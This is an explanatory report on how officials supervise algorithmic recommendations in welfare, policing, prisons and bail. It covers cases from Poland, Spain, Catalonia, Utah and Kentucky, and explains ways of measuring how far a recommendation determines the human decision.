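Unlike Lind, who had the power to grant Pryce's claim but did not read his medical notes, the Australian assessor has training and first-hand knowledge of the person but cannot alter the decision. She would meet most of the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful involvement but fail the one that requires authority to alter the decision. The delegate would fail it too. Yet no classification takes effect until the delegate approves it, so there is a human in the loop by Baum and Laux's test.

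If the January route opens as planned, a delegate who disagrees with a level will be able to send the case to the department's reviewers, but she won't be able to change the level herself. The reviewers will be able to change it if the law gives them that power.

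## How often officials depart from recommendations, and why

Most officials who use algorithms can override a recommendation they disagree with, a power that Australian assessors lost. Published figures suggest that officials seldom use this power, but the best-known figures are old and measure different things.

### Poland's job centres

Until 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the system used 24 pieces of information. Eight, including age, gender and disability, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which a clerk matched the person's answers to a fixed list. About two thirds of people got the second profile, which had the most resources. Around 30% got the third, which was meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, but in practice job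 centres had little to offer them.

Clerks overrode the computer's profile in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to "early statistics" that AlgorithmWatch reports without dates or the number of cases. The rate may have changed in later years.

Clerks must often have accepted the profiles without much enthusiasm for the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of respondents called it useless in their daily work. (AlgorithmWatch describes the respondents as job centres, while GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes them as job centre staff.) A clerk could think a profile accurate and still find it useless if her office had no money for the services that came with it. But 80% of job centres also wanted the system changed.

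Offices probably differed widely in ways the national figure doesn't show. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's decision was final, while in others clerks treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Almost 350 towns and cities had job centres. If 320 offices never overrode the computer and another 30 of the same size overrode it in one case out of ten, the national rate would be about 0.9%. An unemployed person's chance of getting a second opinion would then depend almost entirely on where they lived.

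Clerks could also avoid the system's recommendation without overriding it, by changing an answer they had entered. One interview question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and had 22 possible answers. A clerk who wanted someone to get the second profile could try a different answer, and would have nothing to override if the computer then produced that profile. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted the profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations, but not how often or by what method. Clerks had some reason to avoid an official override, because the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute.

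Poland's government had abandoned the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against it. The court objected that the government had decided what data the system could use, when parliament should have set this out in law. The ruling had little to do with how clerks behaved.

### Two risk tools in Spain

VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's system for women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software estimates the risk of another attack. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, the score determines the protection a woman receives. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest she gets an alarm button.

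Officers reportedly left the VioGén score unchanged 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which the auditing organisation Eticas produced with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence, takes this figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The audit's introduction gives neither a period nor a number of cases, and it describes the figure first as the share of scores that stayed the same and then as the share of officers who chose not to alter them. These shares can be very different. If every officer scored 20 cases and altered one score, 95% of scores would stay the same, but no officer would have left all their scores unchanged.

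Frequent agreement alone can't establish Eticas's conclusion that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system", though it may be true of many of them. AlgorithmWatch describes only a power to raise the score. If officers could not lower it, the 95% of cases in which they kept the score would also include every case in which an officer thought it too high.

Better evidence is hard to obtain. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries New York Times reporting, reports that the Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm. The government has since announced significant updates to the system, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025), so a figure from 2014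 may no longer describe how officers use it.

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate an inmate's risk of reoffending or being violent in prison, among other risks. Staff usually interview each inmate every six months and enter risk factors, and the program returns a risk level of high, medium or low. About 100 "validators" then decide whether that level is right. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, as saying that the validators' level matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

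An official gave this estimate in an interview, again without a period or a number of cases. It also concerns only the level of risk, which is one consideration among others in decisions about leave and parole. Camps said a low level does not mean an inmate will get out and a high one does not prevent it. So validators could agree with nearly every score, and the prison could still go against many of them later.

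Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the tool, records new cut-offs in 2011 and a larger revision in 2017, and recommends replacing the model with a more modern one. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that the Catalan government planned an update that year. It also reports that, of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time. Staff had no current recommendation to accept or reject for those prisoners, so agreement rates don't cover them.

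*El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal paper, draws strong conclusions from these two systems. It argues that automation bias and institutional caution lead officials to set aside their own judgement, and that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. The paper relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents. These can show that officials have reasons to defer, but measuring how often they defer requires knowing what they would have decided without the score.

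### Experiments

An experimenter can test how advice affects decisions by giving similar people the same case with different advice. But nobody goes to prison or loses a benefit as a result, so participants have less reason to be careful or afraid than officials deciding real cases.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw predictions about the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted those predictions. The researchers told some participants that the predictions came from an algorithm and told others that they came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's predictions than the expert's, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

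The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public.

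In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether defendants awaiting trial would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The score also tended to raise their predictions of risk for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

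Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), a later experiment with 2,140 people, asked for decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a score made participants give more weight to risk when they chose whether to release a defendant, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a second task, about government loans for home improvements, the score made participants more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. An official could therefore be right to think she had made up her own mind, even though the score had changed how much weight she gave to risk. Participants did not have to be judges or loan officers, though, and a judge who has decided thousands of cases may be harder to influence.

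*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave hiring and lending decisions to about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some had advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants followed the two AIs about equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

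These findings conflict less than they appear to. The Dutch experiments compared an algorithm with a human adviser, so they show that people did not defer more to the algorithm than to the human, but not that people ignored it. The Joint Research Centre compared a good adviser with a bad one and found that professionals did not distinguish between them. Both findings could be true of Lind, who might trust the score no more than a colleague's note and still fail to notice when either was wrong.

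In a 2022 article, Green wrote that the "vast majority" of the research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies require of them. Later results from the Joint Research Centre support his conclusion on detecting discrimination. But people can also fail at oversight by rejecting good advice, so these findings don't mean that officials always follow the machine.

In all these experiments, the advice was a score or a short recommendation. A language model can add a page of fluent reasons, and the effect of this isn't obvious. The reasons might expose a mistake, for example by saying that Pryce's son cooks for him when he has no son. They might also make a wrong answer more convincing. The Home Office's pilot of asylum summaries could not test whether officials would catch errors, because specialists had screened the summaries first. The Home Office could test this safely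 by inserting errors into some summaries of closed cases and comparing officials' decisions.

### Why officials accept recommendations

Researchers have often explained why officials defer to algorithms by the limits of human attention. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish profiling system, argues that this explanation leaves out the setting in which caseworkers supervise an algorithm, and identifies factors in policy, organisation, professionalism and technology that shape what they do. For example, training to resist automation bias will not help a clerk whose manager objects to overrides.

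People come to trust a system that is usually right, even if it is poor at finding the cases that matter most. Dribia found that the full version of RisCanvi gave a high rating to only 28% of the inmates who went on to reoffend violently, and to 10% of those who did not. At those rates, if a prison service assessed 1,000 inmates and 50 later committed a violent offence, 96% of the inmates not rated high would not reoffend violently, but the system would have missed 36 of the 50 who did.

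| | Rated high | Rated medium or low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend violently | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Do not reoffend violently | 94 | 856 | 950 |

A validator who accepted all 892 medium and low ratings would be wrong about 36 people, or 4%. From experience, she would conclude that these ratings are very reliable, although the tool had missed 36 of the 50 people it was supposed to find. The high ratings are wrong much more often, but she would have few chances to learn this, because an inmate who stays in prison cannot show that he would have behaved well outside.

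Even experts can rely on advice in this way. The EDPS paper describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. This is stronger evidence of automation bias than the paper's example from Durham, where police officers often followed HART, a tool that predicted reoffending. The experiment had known right answers, whereas the Durham officers may often have agreed with the tool for good reasons.

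**Caseload.** AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason Polish clerks accepted the computer's profile. Eticas cites a suggestion that Spanish police also question the score less as their workload grows. An agency could check this by comparing the same officials in busy and quiet weeks. If they override less in busy weeks, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, and the claims are otherwise similar, lack of time is probably the cause.

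**The duty to justify an override.** In many systems an official can accept a recommendation with a click but has to explain a departure, as Australian assessors do. At forty claims a day, Lind has ten and a half minutes for each, so a ten-minute explanation would take nearly all the time she has for another claim. She might reasonably save her overrides for the worst mistakes and accept a doubtful refusal.

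Agencies have good reason to ask officials to explain overrides, because an unexplained override could reflect favouritism or prejudice. An unexplained acceptance could also reflect prejudice, as the second Dutch experiment suggests. An agency could ask for a short reason in a random tenth of all decisions, whether or not they followed the recommendation. Lind would then write about four reasons a day, and overriding would no longer take her more work than agreeing.

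**Fear of blame.** Polish clerks also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The EDPS paper notes that operators may hesitate to override the system in case it turns out to have been right. Fear of blame can deter even an official whose judgement is better than the system's. Suppose the system is wrong in 10% of a certain kind of claim and Lind is wrong in 8%. If her manager blames her for half of the mistakes she makes when she overrides the system, but a tenth of those she makes when she follows it, her chance of blame is 4% when she overrides and 1% when she follows. Following the system is safer for her, although claimants would be better off if she used her own judgement.

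Fear of blame can also give officials a reason to override the computer. A Spanish officer might fear leaving a woman's score too low much more than raising it. If officers still rarely raised scores, perhaps they felt that following the protocol protected them enough from blame, or they knew that the police could not give every woman more protection. The 95% figure does not show which explanation is right.

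**Missing information.** An official who sees only a score, as Lind did, has no basis for disagreeing with it. According to the EDPS paper, operators may also defer to a system that uses complex, specialised data because they do not feel qualified to challenge it. More time would help Lind, who could then read Pryce's medical notes, but it would do little for an official who cannot interpret the evidence.

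### Why officials resist them

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2021) observed a large urban police department and a mid-sized criminal court in the United States. They found that police officers and legal professionals resented predictive tools because they feared the tools would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. They put off using the tools, ignored them, or kept the data behind them incomplete, so few needed to refuse a recommendation openly. A log of overrides might therefore record almost none of this resistance.

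Seeing an algorithm make a mistake can also make people less willing to rely on it. In the experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make errors were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. Officials rarely see RisCanvi fail, which might have the opposite effect and lead them to trust it. An official's attitude may therefore depend on whether she has happened to see a bad mistake, which is a poor guide to the system's overall accuracy.

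Officials may also disagree with a recommendation because they have information the system lacks, or because they have a different aim. A score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date doesn't account for how jail would affect his children, which a judge may properly consider. Field studies of American courts and child-protection agencies have found that officials often depart from scores, though whether this improves decisions is a separate question.

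Extra knowledge can also bring in prejudice. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, told AlgorithmWatch that staff would assess an Afghan inmate's risk differently depending on whether he was illiterate or an industrial engineer, whatever the tool's output. He offered this as an example of how professionals avoid bias, but it could equally show staff treating an educated man more leniently. An auditor who saw only that staff had departed from the score could not tell which had happened.

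Dutch police officers resisted recommendations more selectively. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations of the system's reasoning made no difference to their trust. Such officers could catch a plainly wrong recommendation, but they would be much less likely to accept one that corrected their own mistake.

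## Measuring how far the recommendation determines the decision

An officer who follows a recommendation because it matches her intuition would probably have made the same decision without it. An agency can find out how much she delegates only by comparing what she decided with what she would have decided if the recommendation had been different or absent. It can observe only her actual decision, so every measure of influence depends on estimating what she would have decided otherwise.

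### Override rate

The override rate needs the least data:

override rate = decisions that depart from the recommendation ÷ all decisions made with a recommendation.

To calculate how often the final decision differs from the recommendation, the agency needs only a record of both in each case. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a paper on how people rely on AI advice, instead uses the share of cases in which the two match, which it calls the agreement fraction.

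Suppose two offices each decided 1,000 cases, and their decisions matched the system's recommendations in 950. In the first office, officials would have reached the system's answer on their own in those 950 cases, and they overrode it in the 50 where they disagreed. In the second, officials would have reached the system's answer on their own in only 700 cases. They disagreed with it in the other 300 and gave way in 250 of those.

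| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' own judgement matched the recommendation | 950 | 700 |
| Officials' own judgement differed | 50 | 300 |
| Officials gave up their own judgement | 0 | 250 |
| Final decisions that matched the recommendation | 950 | 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

The override rates are the same in both offices, even though the recommendations changed no decisions in the first and a quarter of all decisions in the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, also criticises agreement as a measure because it does not show how the advice influenced people's behaviour.

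A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Officials might override 30% of recommendations because they read the files carefully, or because they dislike the system and ignore it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate desirable oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers a more mathematical measure of the human's share in an outcome. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain an outcome is:

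human share = H(decision, given everything the automation produced) ÷ H(decision).

The share is 0 if the system's outputs completely determine the decision, and 1 if knowing the outputs does not help an observer predict the decision. Suppose both offices' systems recommend refusal in half of all cases, and officials override refusals and approvals equally often. If the recommendation is the system's only output, the human share is about 0.29 in both offices, so this measure does not distinguish them either. An official who tosses a coin for every case would also score 1. A later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), adapts the approach to past events. For a single past case, it adds a measure of whether the person's action was reasonable, on which the coin-tosser would presumably score poorly.

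### Switch fraction

The switch fraction separates the two offices because it counts only the cases where the official and the system initially disagreed:

switch fraction = initial disagreements in which the official adopted the recommendation ÷ all initial disagreements.

This rate is 0% in the first office (0 out of 50) and 83% in the second (250 out of 300). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance in nearly the same way, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. The measure is undefined when the two agree, because nobody can tell which one the person followed.

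Researchers sometimes describe the denominator differently. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, describes the switch fraction as the proportion of cases in which participants changed their initial answer to match the AI's. Taken literally, that would give the second office 25% instead of 83%. Similarly, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This effect could be small, or it could be large if participants' initial predictions rarely differed from the algorithm's.

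A switch can be correct and carefully considered. Lind might first decide to grant a claim, see a recommendation to refuse it, look at the file again and find an income figure she had missed. The switch fraction counts this the same way as switching without rechecking the file, so we need separate evidence to tell whether switches improve decisions.

The measure also requires the official's own judgement from before she saw the recommendation. An agency that does not want to record this in every case can estimate it from a sample. Let A be the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, and A₀ the share that would have matched if officials had not seen it. If nobody abandons a recommendation she already agreed with, then

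switch fraction = (A − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀).

To estimate A₀, the agency could hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases. Suppose officials in the second office decided 200 cases without seeing the recommendation and matched it in 140 of them, or 70%. Allowing for sampling error of about six percentage points either way, the switch fraction would be between roughly 79% and 86%. The method is much less precise in the first office because officials there rarely disagree with the system. If they matched 190 of 200 hidden recommendations, the switch fraction could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40%.

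### How recording a first judgement changes behaviour

The more obvious method is to make officials enter their own decision before the software shows them the recommendation. But this can change the behaviour the agency is trying to measure.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's assessment to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could revise their answer.

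The AI gave a percentage confidence for each finding, and a red flag appeared at 60% or above. A finding at 61% should look much like one at 59%, so a jump in diagnoses at the cut-off suggests that the flag influenced the radiologists. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start, and 11 points for those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing it.

The two groups agreed with the AI at almost the same rate, 91% and 89%. Most findings were absent from most X-rays, and both the radiologists and the AI usually recognised this. These easy cases made up so much of the total that the agreement rates hid most of the difference in the AI's influence.

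The radiologists who gave a diagnosis first rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which the researchers equate to 5% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI. (The 11-point jump seems large for a group that changed so little, so some of it may reflect real differences between the X-rays.)

If a benefits office introduced this procedure and found a switch fraction of 5%, it could not conclude that its officials had been just as independent before. Lind would have to think about Pryce's claim before entering a first judgement, whereas under the old procedure she only confirmed the recommendation. The new step might therefore be a good safeguard, but it would make her earlier behaviour harder to measure. She might also learn to enter "refuse" every time to see the recommendation sooner, which would make the data useless.

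This was a small study of experts looking at dogs, and earlier experiments with non-experts had mixed results. One of them, which Fogliato also worked on, found no such effect. Still, the problem affects much of the published evidence. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for an answer both before and after the advice, and 20 used novices. The results of these studies may not apply to experienced officials who see the recommendation as soon as they open a file.

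Withholding the recommendation in a sample of cases avoids some of this trouble, because officials can work as usual on the rest. They would still know which cases had no recommendation, and might take more care over those.

### Weight of advice

An official who grants or refuses a claim must either follow the recommendation or not. If she sets an amount, she can also move part of the way towards it. The weight of advice measures how far she moves:

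weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial).

Suppose Lind thinks Pryce needs 10 hours of care a week, the system recommends 6, and Lind settles on 7. The weight of advice is (7 − 10) ÷ (6 − 10), or 0.75. It would be 0 if she stayed at 10 and 1 if she accepted 6. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this measure alongside the switch fraction, in a field that draws on research into how people use advice from other people.

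Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice requires people to make a judgement before they see the recommendation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the measure distinguishes a person who moved a long way towards a model's prediction from one who started close to it. Both may end close to the model's prediction, but the weight of advice is high for the first person and low for the second.

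The formula divides by zero when the official's initial number matches the system's, and it is unreliable when the two are close. If Lind begins at 6.5 hours, sees advice of 6 and settles on 5.5, the weight is 2, although she moved by only an hour. An analyst can leave out cases with small gaps or limit the weight to between 0 and 1, but both choices affect the result.

The method of averaging also affects the result. Suppose Lind moves the full hour when the gap is 1 hour, but only 2 hours when the gap is 10. Her weights are 1 and 0.2, which average 0.6. If the analyst instead fits a single weight to both cases by ordinary regression, the larger gap dominates and the weight is about 0.21. An analyst who reports either figure should therefore explain how they calculated it.

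An average can also hide that some people ignore the advice. An average of 0.5 may mean that every official moved halfway towards the advice, or that half accepted it in full and the others ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) avoids this problem by measuring how often people change their answer separately from how far they move when they do.

Officials may now also get advice from a source the agency does not know about. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a forecasting game with 69 participants. In some rounds, participants received recommendations from both an organisation's AI and a personal AI assistant. They used both, and gave their own first forecast about a third of the total weight. If Lind privately asked a chatbot about Pryce and it suggested 7 hours, the formula would attribute her whole change of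 mind to the agency's system.

### Causal effect

The strongest measure compares what happens to the same case under different recommendations. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, call this algorithmic sensitivity and define it as

AS = E[Y(high) − Y(low)].

Y is 1 if the person gets a favourable decision and 0 if not. "High" is a more favourable score than "low" for the same person, and E is the average over everyone. If officials would grant 60% of a group of claims when they saw high scores and 35% of the same claims when they saw low ones, the algorithmic sensitivity would be 0.25, or 25 percentage points. This measure doesn't require knowing the right decision or having the official record a first judgement.

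Researchers measure the effect of a recommendation by showing officials different recommendations for similar groups of people, preferably at random. Comparing claimants with high and low scores would not be enough, because people with high scores for need usually do need more help, so Lind's office might grant more of their claims even if nobody could see the scores. An official also can't decide the same claim twice without remembering the first time.

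Deliberately showing an official a worse score raises an ethical problem because it could harm the person being assessed. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a trial at a selective American university by building two models that were about equally good at predicting admission but often gave the same applicant different scores. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, so nobody received a score from a model known to be inferior.

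The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score raised their chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, so someone who only compared admission rates could have inferred a strong influence that did not appear in the experiment.

The result does not rule out a modest influence. With a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, the true effect could plausibly be as high as about 1.1 points. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so an effect that large would raise their chances of admission by roughly a quarter. The two scores differed by only about two steps on a ten-step scale, on average. Because officers saw a score for every applicant, the trial could not measure the effect of showing a score compared with showing none.

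*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in four Utah counties that tested how far a recommendation determines judges' decisions. Judges there make the first decision about bail from paper files, without a hearing. For some defendants, chosen at random, they also saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score calculated from age and criminal history. The researchers also had the recommendations that judges did not see, so they could compare them with the judges' decisions. The analysis covers 9,855 cases, and the table gives shares of all cases in each group. "Release" means that the judge did not require cash bail.

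| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Recommended release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Recommended against release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Recommended against release, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

By these figures, when judges could not see the system's recommendations, they released about 20% of the defendants it recommended for release, compared with 28% when they could. Their overall agreement with the system rose from about 42% to 48%. The formula for estimating the switch fraction from a hidden sample gives about 10%, so the judges kept to their own view in roughly nine out of ten disagreements.

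Measuring a recommendation's influence requires comparing how often judges follow it with how often they would have made the same decision without it. *Man and machine* also reports a trial in which judges who saw PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time. If the decisions of judges in that trial who did not see the recommendations matched them 68% of the time, the recommendations had very little influence. If the figure was only 42%, as in Utah, the influence was large.

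Even a randomised trial may not show how officials would behave outside it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that most such studies treat a judge's tendency to follow recommendations as fixed, although it can depend on how many of her cases come with a recommendation. A Utah judge who saw the score for some defendants might have learned which factors lead to a favourable score and applied the same reasoning to the rest, which would make the measured effect too small.

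### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Researchers can sometimes measure a recommendation's causal effect without an experiment, if the recommendation starts at a particular date or score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses both kinds of cutoff to study bail in Kentucky.

Judges there decided bail within minutes, over the phone, after a court officer described the arrest and the defendant. The officer could also tell the judge a risk level, based on a checklist worth up to 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

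The study covers about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges spared money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so the risk levels themselves might explain part of the increase.

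To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. A defendant with 13 points is not very different from one with 14, but only the first received a recommendation for leniency. After the law took effect, judges spared 16% of defendants just above the cut-off from money bail. The rate was 12.7 percentage points higher for those just below it.

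Part of this gap had causes other than the recommendation. Defendants with 13 points also had the more favourable label "moderate", and fewer of them had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from the new gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

Some judges had not used the risk levels before the law, so the estimate needed one more correction. Albright estimated how often judges had used them by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, a ratio which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the other 20%, the effect of the recommendation was between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% on the original 16%.

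The figures imply that among 100 defendants just below the cut-off, the recommendation changed the decision for about five or six, and judges still rejected the recommended leniency for about 70. The recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by at least 30%, but an auditor who looked only at the high override rate might conclude that it hardly mattered.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. If the defendant committed another crime, the judge could point out that the state had recommended leniency. To test this, Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so the new rules added almost no information about the danger. Leniency still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This fits the earlier argument that officials follow recommendations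 partly because they fear blame.

The study has less than three months of data from before the law, so its estimate of the gap before the law is imprecise. The recommendation also came from the state legislature, and some judges may have been responding to the legislature's authority more than to an algorithm, so a private company's score might have less effect.

The effect on bail decisions may not have extended to how many people were jailed. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found little or no effect on incarceration rates. An agency therefore has to specify which decision it is measuring, since a recommendation can influence a decision without much affecting what happens to people afterwards.

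### When an average misleads

In the Utah trial, recommendations for release made judges more lenient, but recommendations against release hardly changed their decisions. Judges released about 15% of defendants in the second group without the recommendation and 16% with it. An average over all defendants would understate the effect on those recommended for release and suggest an effect on the others that the trial did not find.

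The direction of a recommendation can affect compliance more at some times than at others. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of American judges who face competitive elections, found that they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, so a measurement taken away from an election would have missed the change.

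Influence also depends on the type of case. For the veterinary radiologists, the difference between the two procedures came mainly from findings that were hard to interpret or not critical to the animal's health. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, 76% of diagnoses agreed with it if the radiologist saw the AI's view from the start, compared with 65% if the radiologist diagnosed first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings.

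*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for such differences. In its model, a person compares how well she and the machine would do on average across all the cases that look the same to her, then delegates all of those cases or none. If Lind thinks the system is good at claims with a low score and a short form, she may delegate all of those, including Pryce's, and keep the claims that look complicated.

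Suppose officials in an office initially disagree with the recommendation on 200 claims that look simple and 100 that look complicated. They switch to the recommendation on 190 of the simple-looking claims and 10 of the others. The overall switch fraction is 67%, but it is 95% for the simple-looking claims and 10% for the complicated-looking ones. If some of the simple-looking claims are in fact difficult, the people who made them are getting almost no independent judgement of their cases.

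The choice between percentage points and percentages can reverse a comparison between groups. In Kentucky, the simpler comparison over time showed that the share of defendants avoiding money bail rose by 14.8 points for those with a score of 0 and 10.1 points for those with a score of 13. But before the law, 60% of the first group had avoided money bail, compared with 18% of the second, so the relative increase was about a quarter for the first group and more than half for the second.

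Officials also differ. The American Constitution Society brief reports "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in the two states followed recommendations. A court's average could hide this variation, just as Poland's national override rate could hide differences between job centres. An agency could detect it by calculating the measure for each official, though it would need enough disagreements from each to separate real differences from chance.

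### Time and throughput

Agencies usually know how many cases their staff decide, even if they have no record of first judgements. This gives a limit on the time available:

average time per case ≤ number of officials × working time ÷ number of cases.

The limit can show that officials do not have time to read every file properly, as with Lind's forty claims a day. However, the calculation gives only the most checking they could do and does not measure how far they follow the recommendation. Kentucky's judges took only a few minutes over each decision and still rejected the recommendation in most cases near the cut-off. In the radiology study, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but the AI's flag influenced one group about twice as much as the other.

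Recorded times can also be misleading for a single case. A file may stay open while the official is at lunch, so a log may record forty minutes for a decision that took one. Fogliato and colleagues excluded any image on which a participant spent more than 15 minutes, about 3% of the total, assuming the person had taken a break. A very short time is better evidence, because an official who had a fifty-page file open for twenty seconds cannot have read it all.

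Throughput figures are even less informative without staff numbers. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, Palantir's military targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran. If one person had approved all of them in turn, she would have had at most 86 seconds for each. If 100 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent nearly two and a half hours on a target, and some may have examined targets before the 24 hours began. The time per decision can't be worked out from the count unless the military also discloses how many people reviewed the targets and when.

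## Measuring whether human changes improve decisions

The measures of influence do not show whether the official or the system was right. An official who is fully independent of a system can still make worse decisions than the system would.

Suppose the system in Lind's office makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and 100 are wrong. Officials override 50 recommendations, of which 20 were wrong and 30 were right.

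| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official overrode it | 20 mistakes corrected | 30 new mistakes | 50 |
| Official followed it | 80 mistakes left | 870 correct decisions | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

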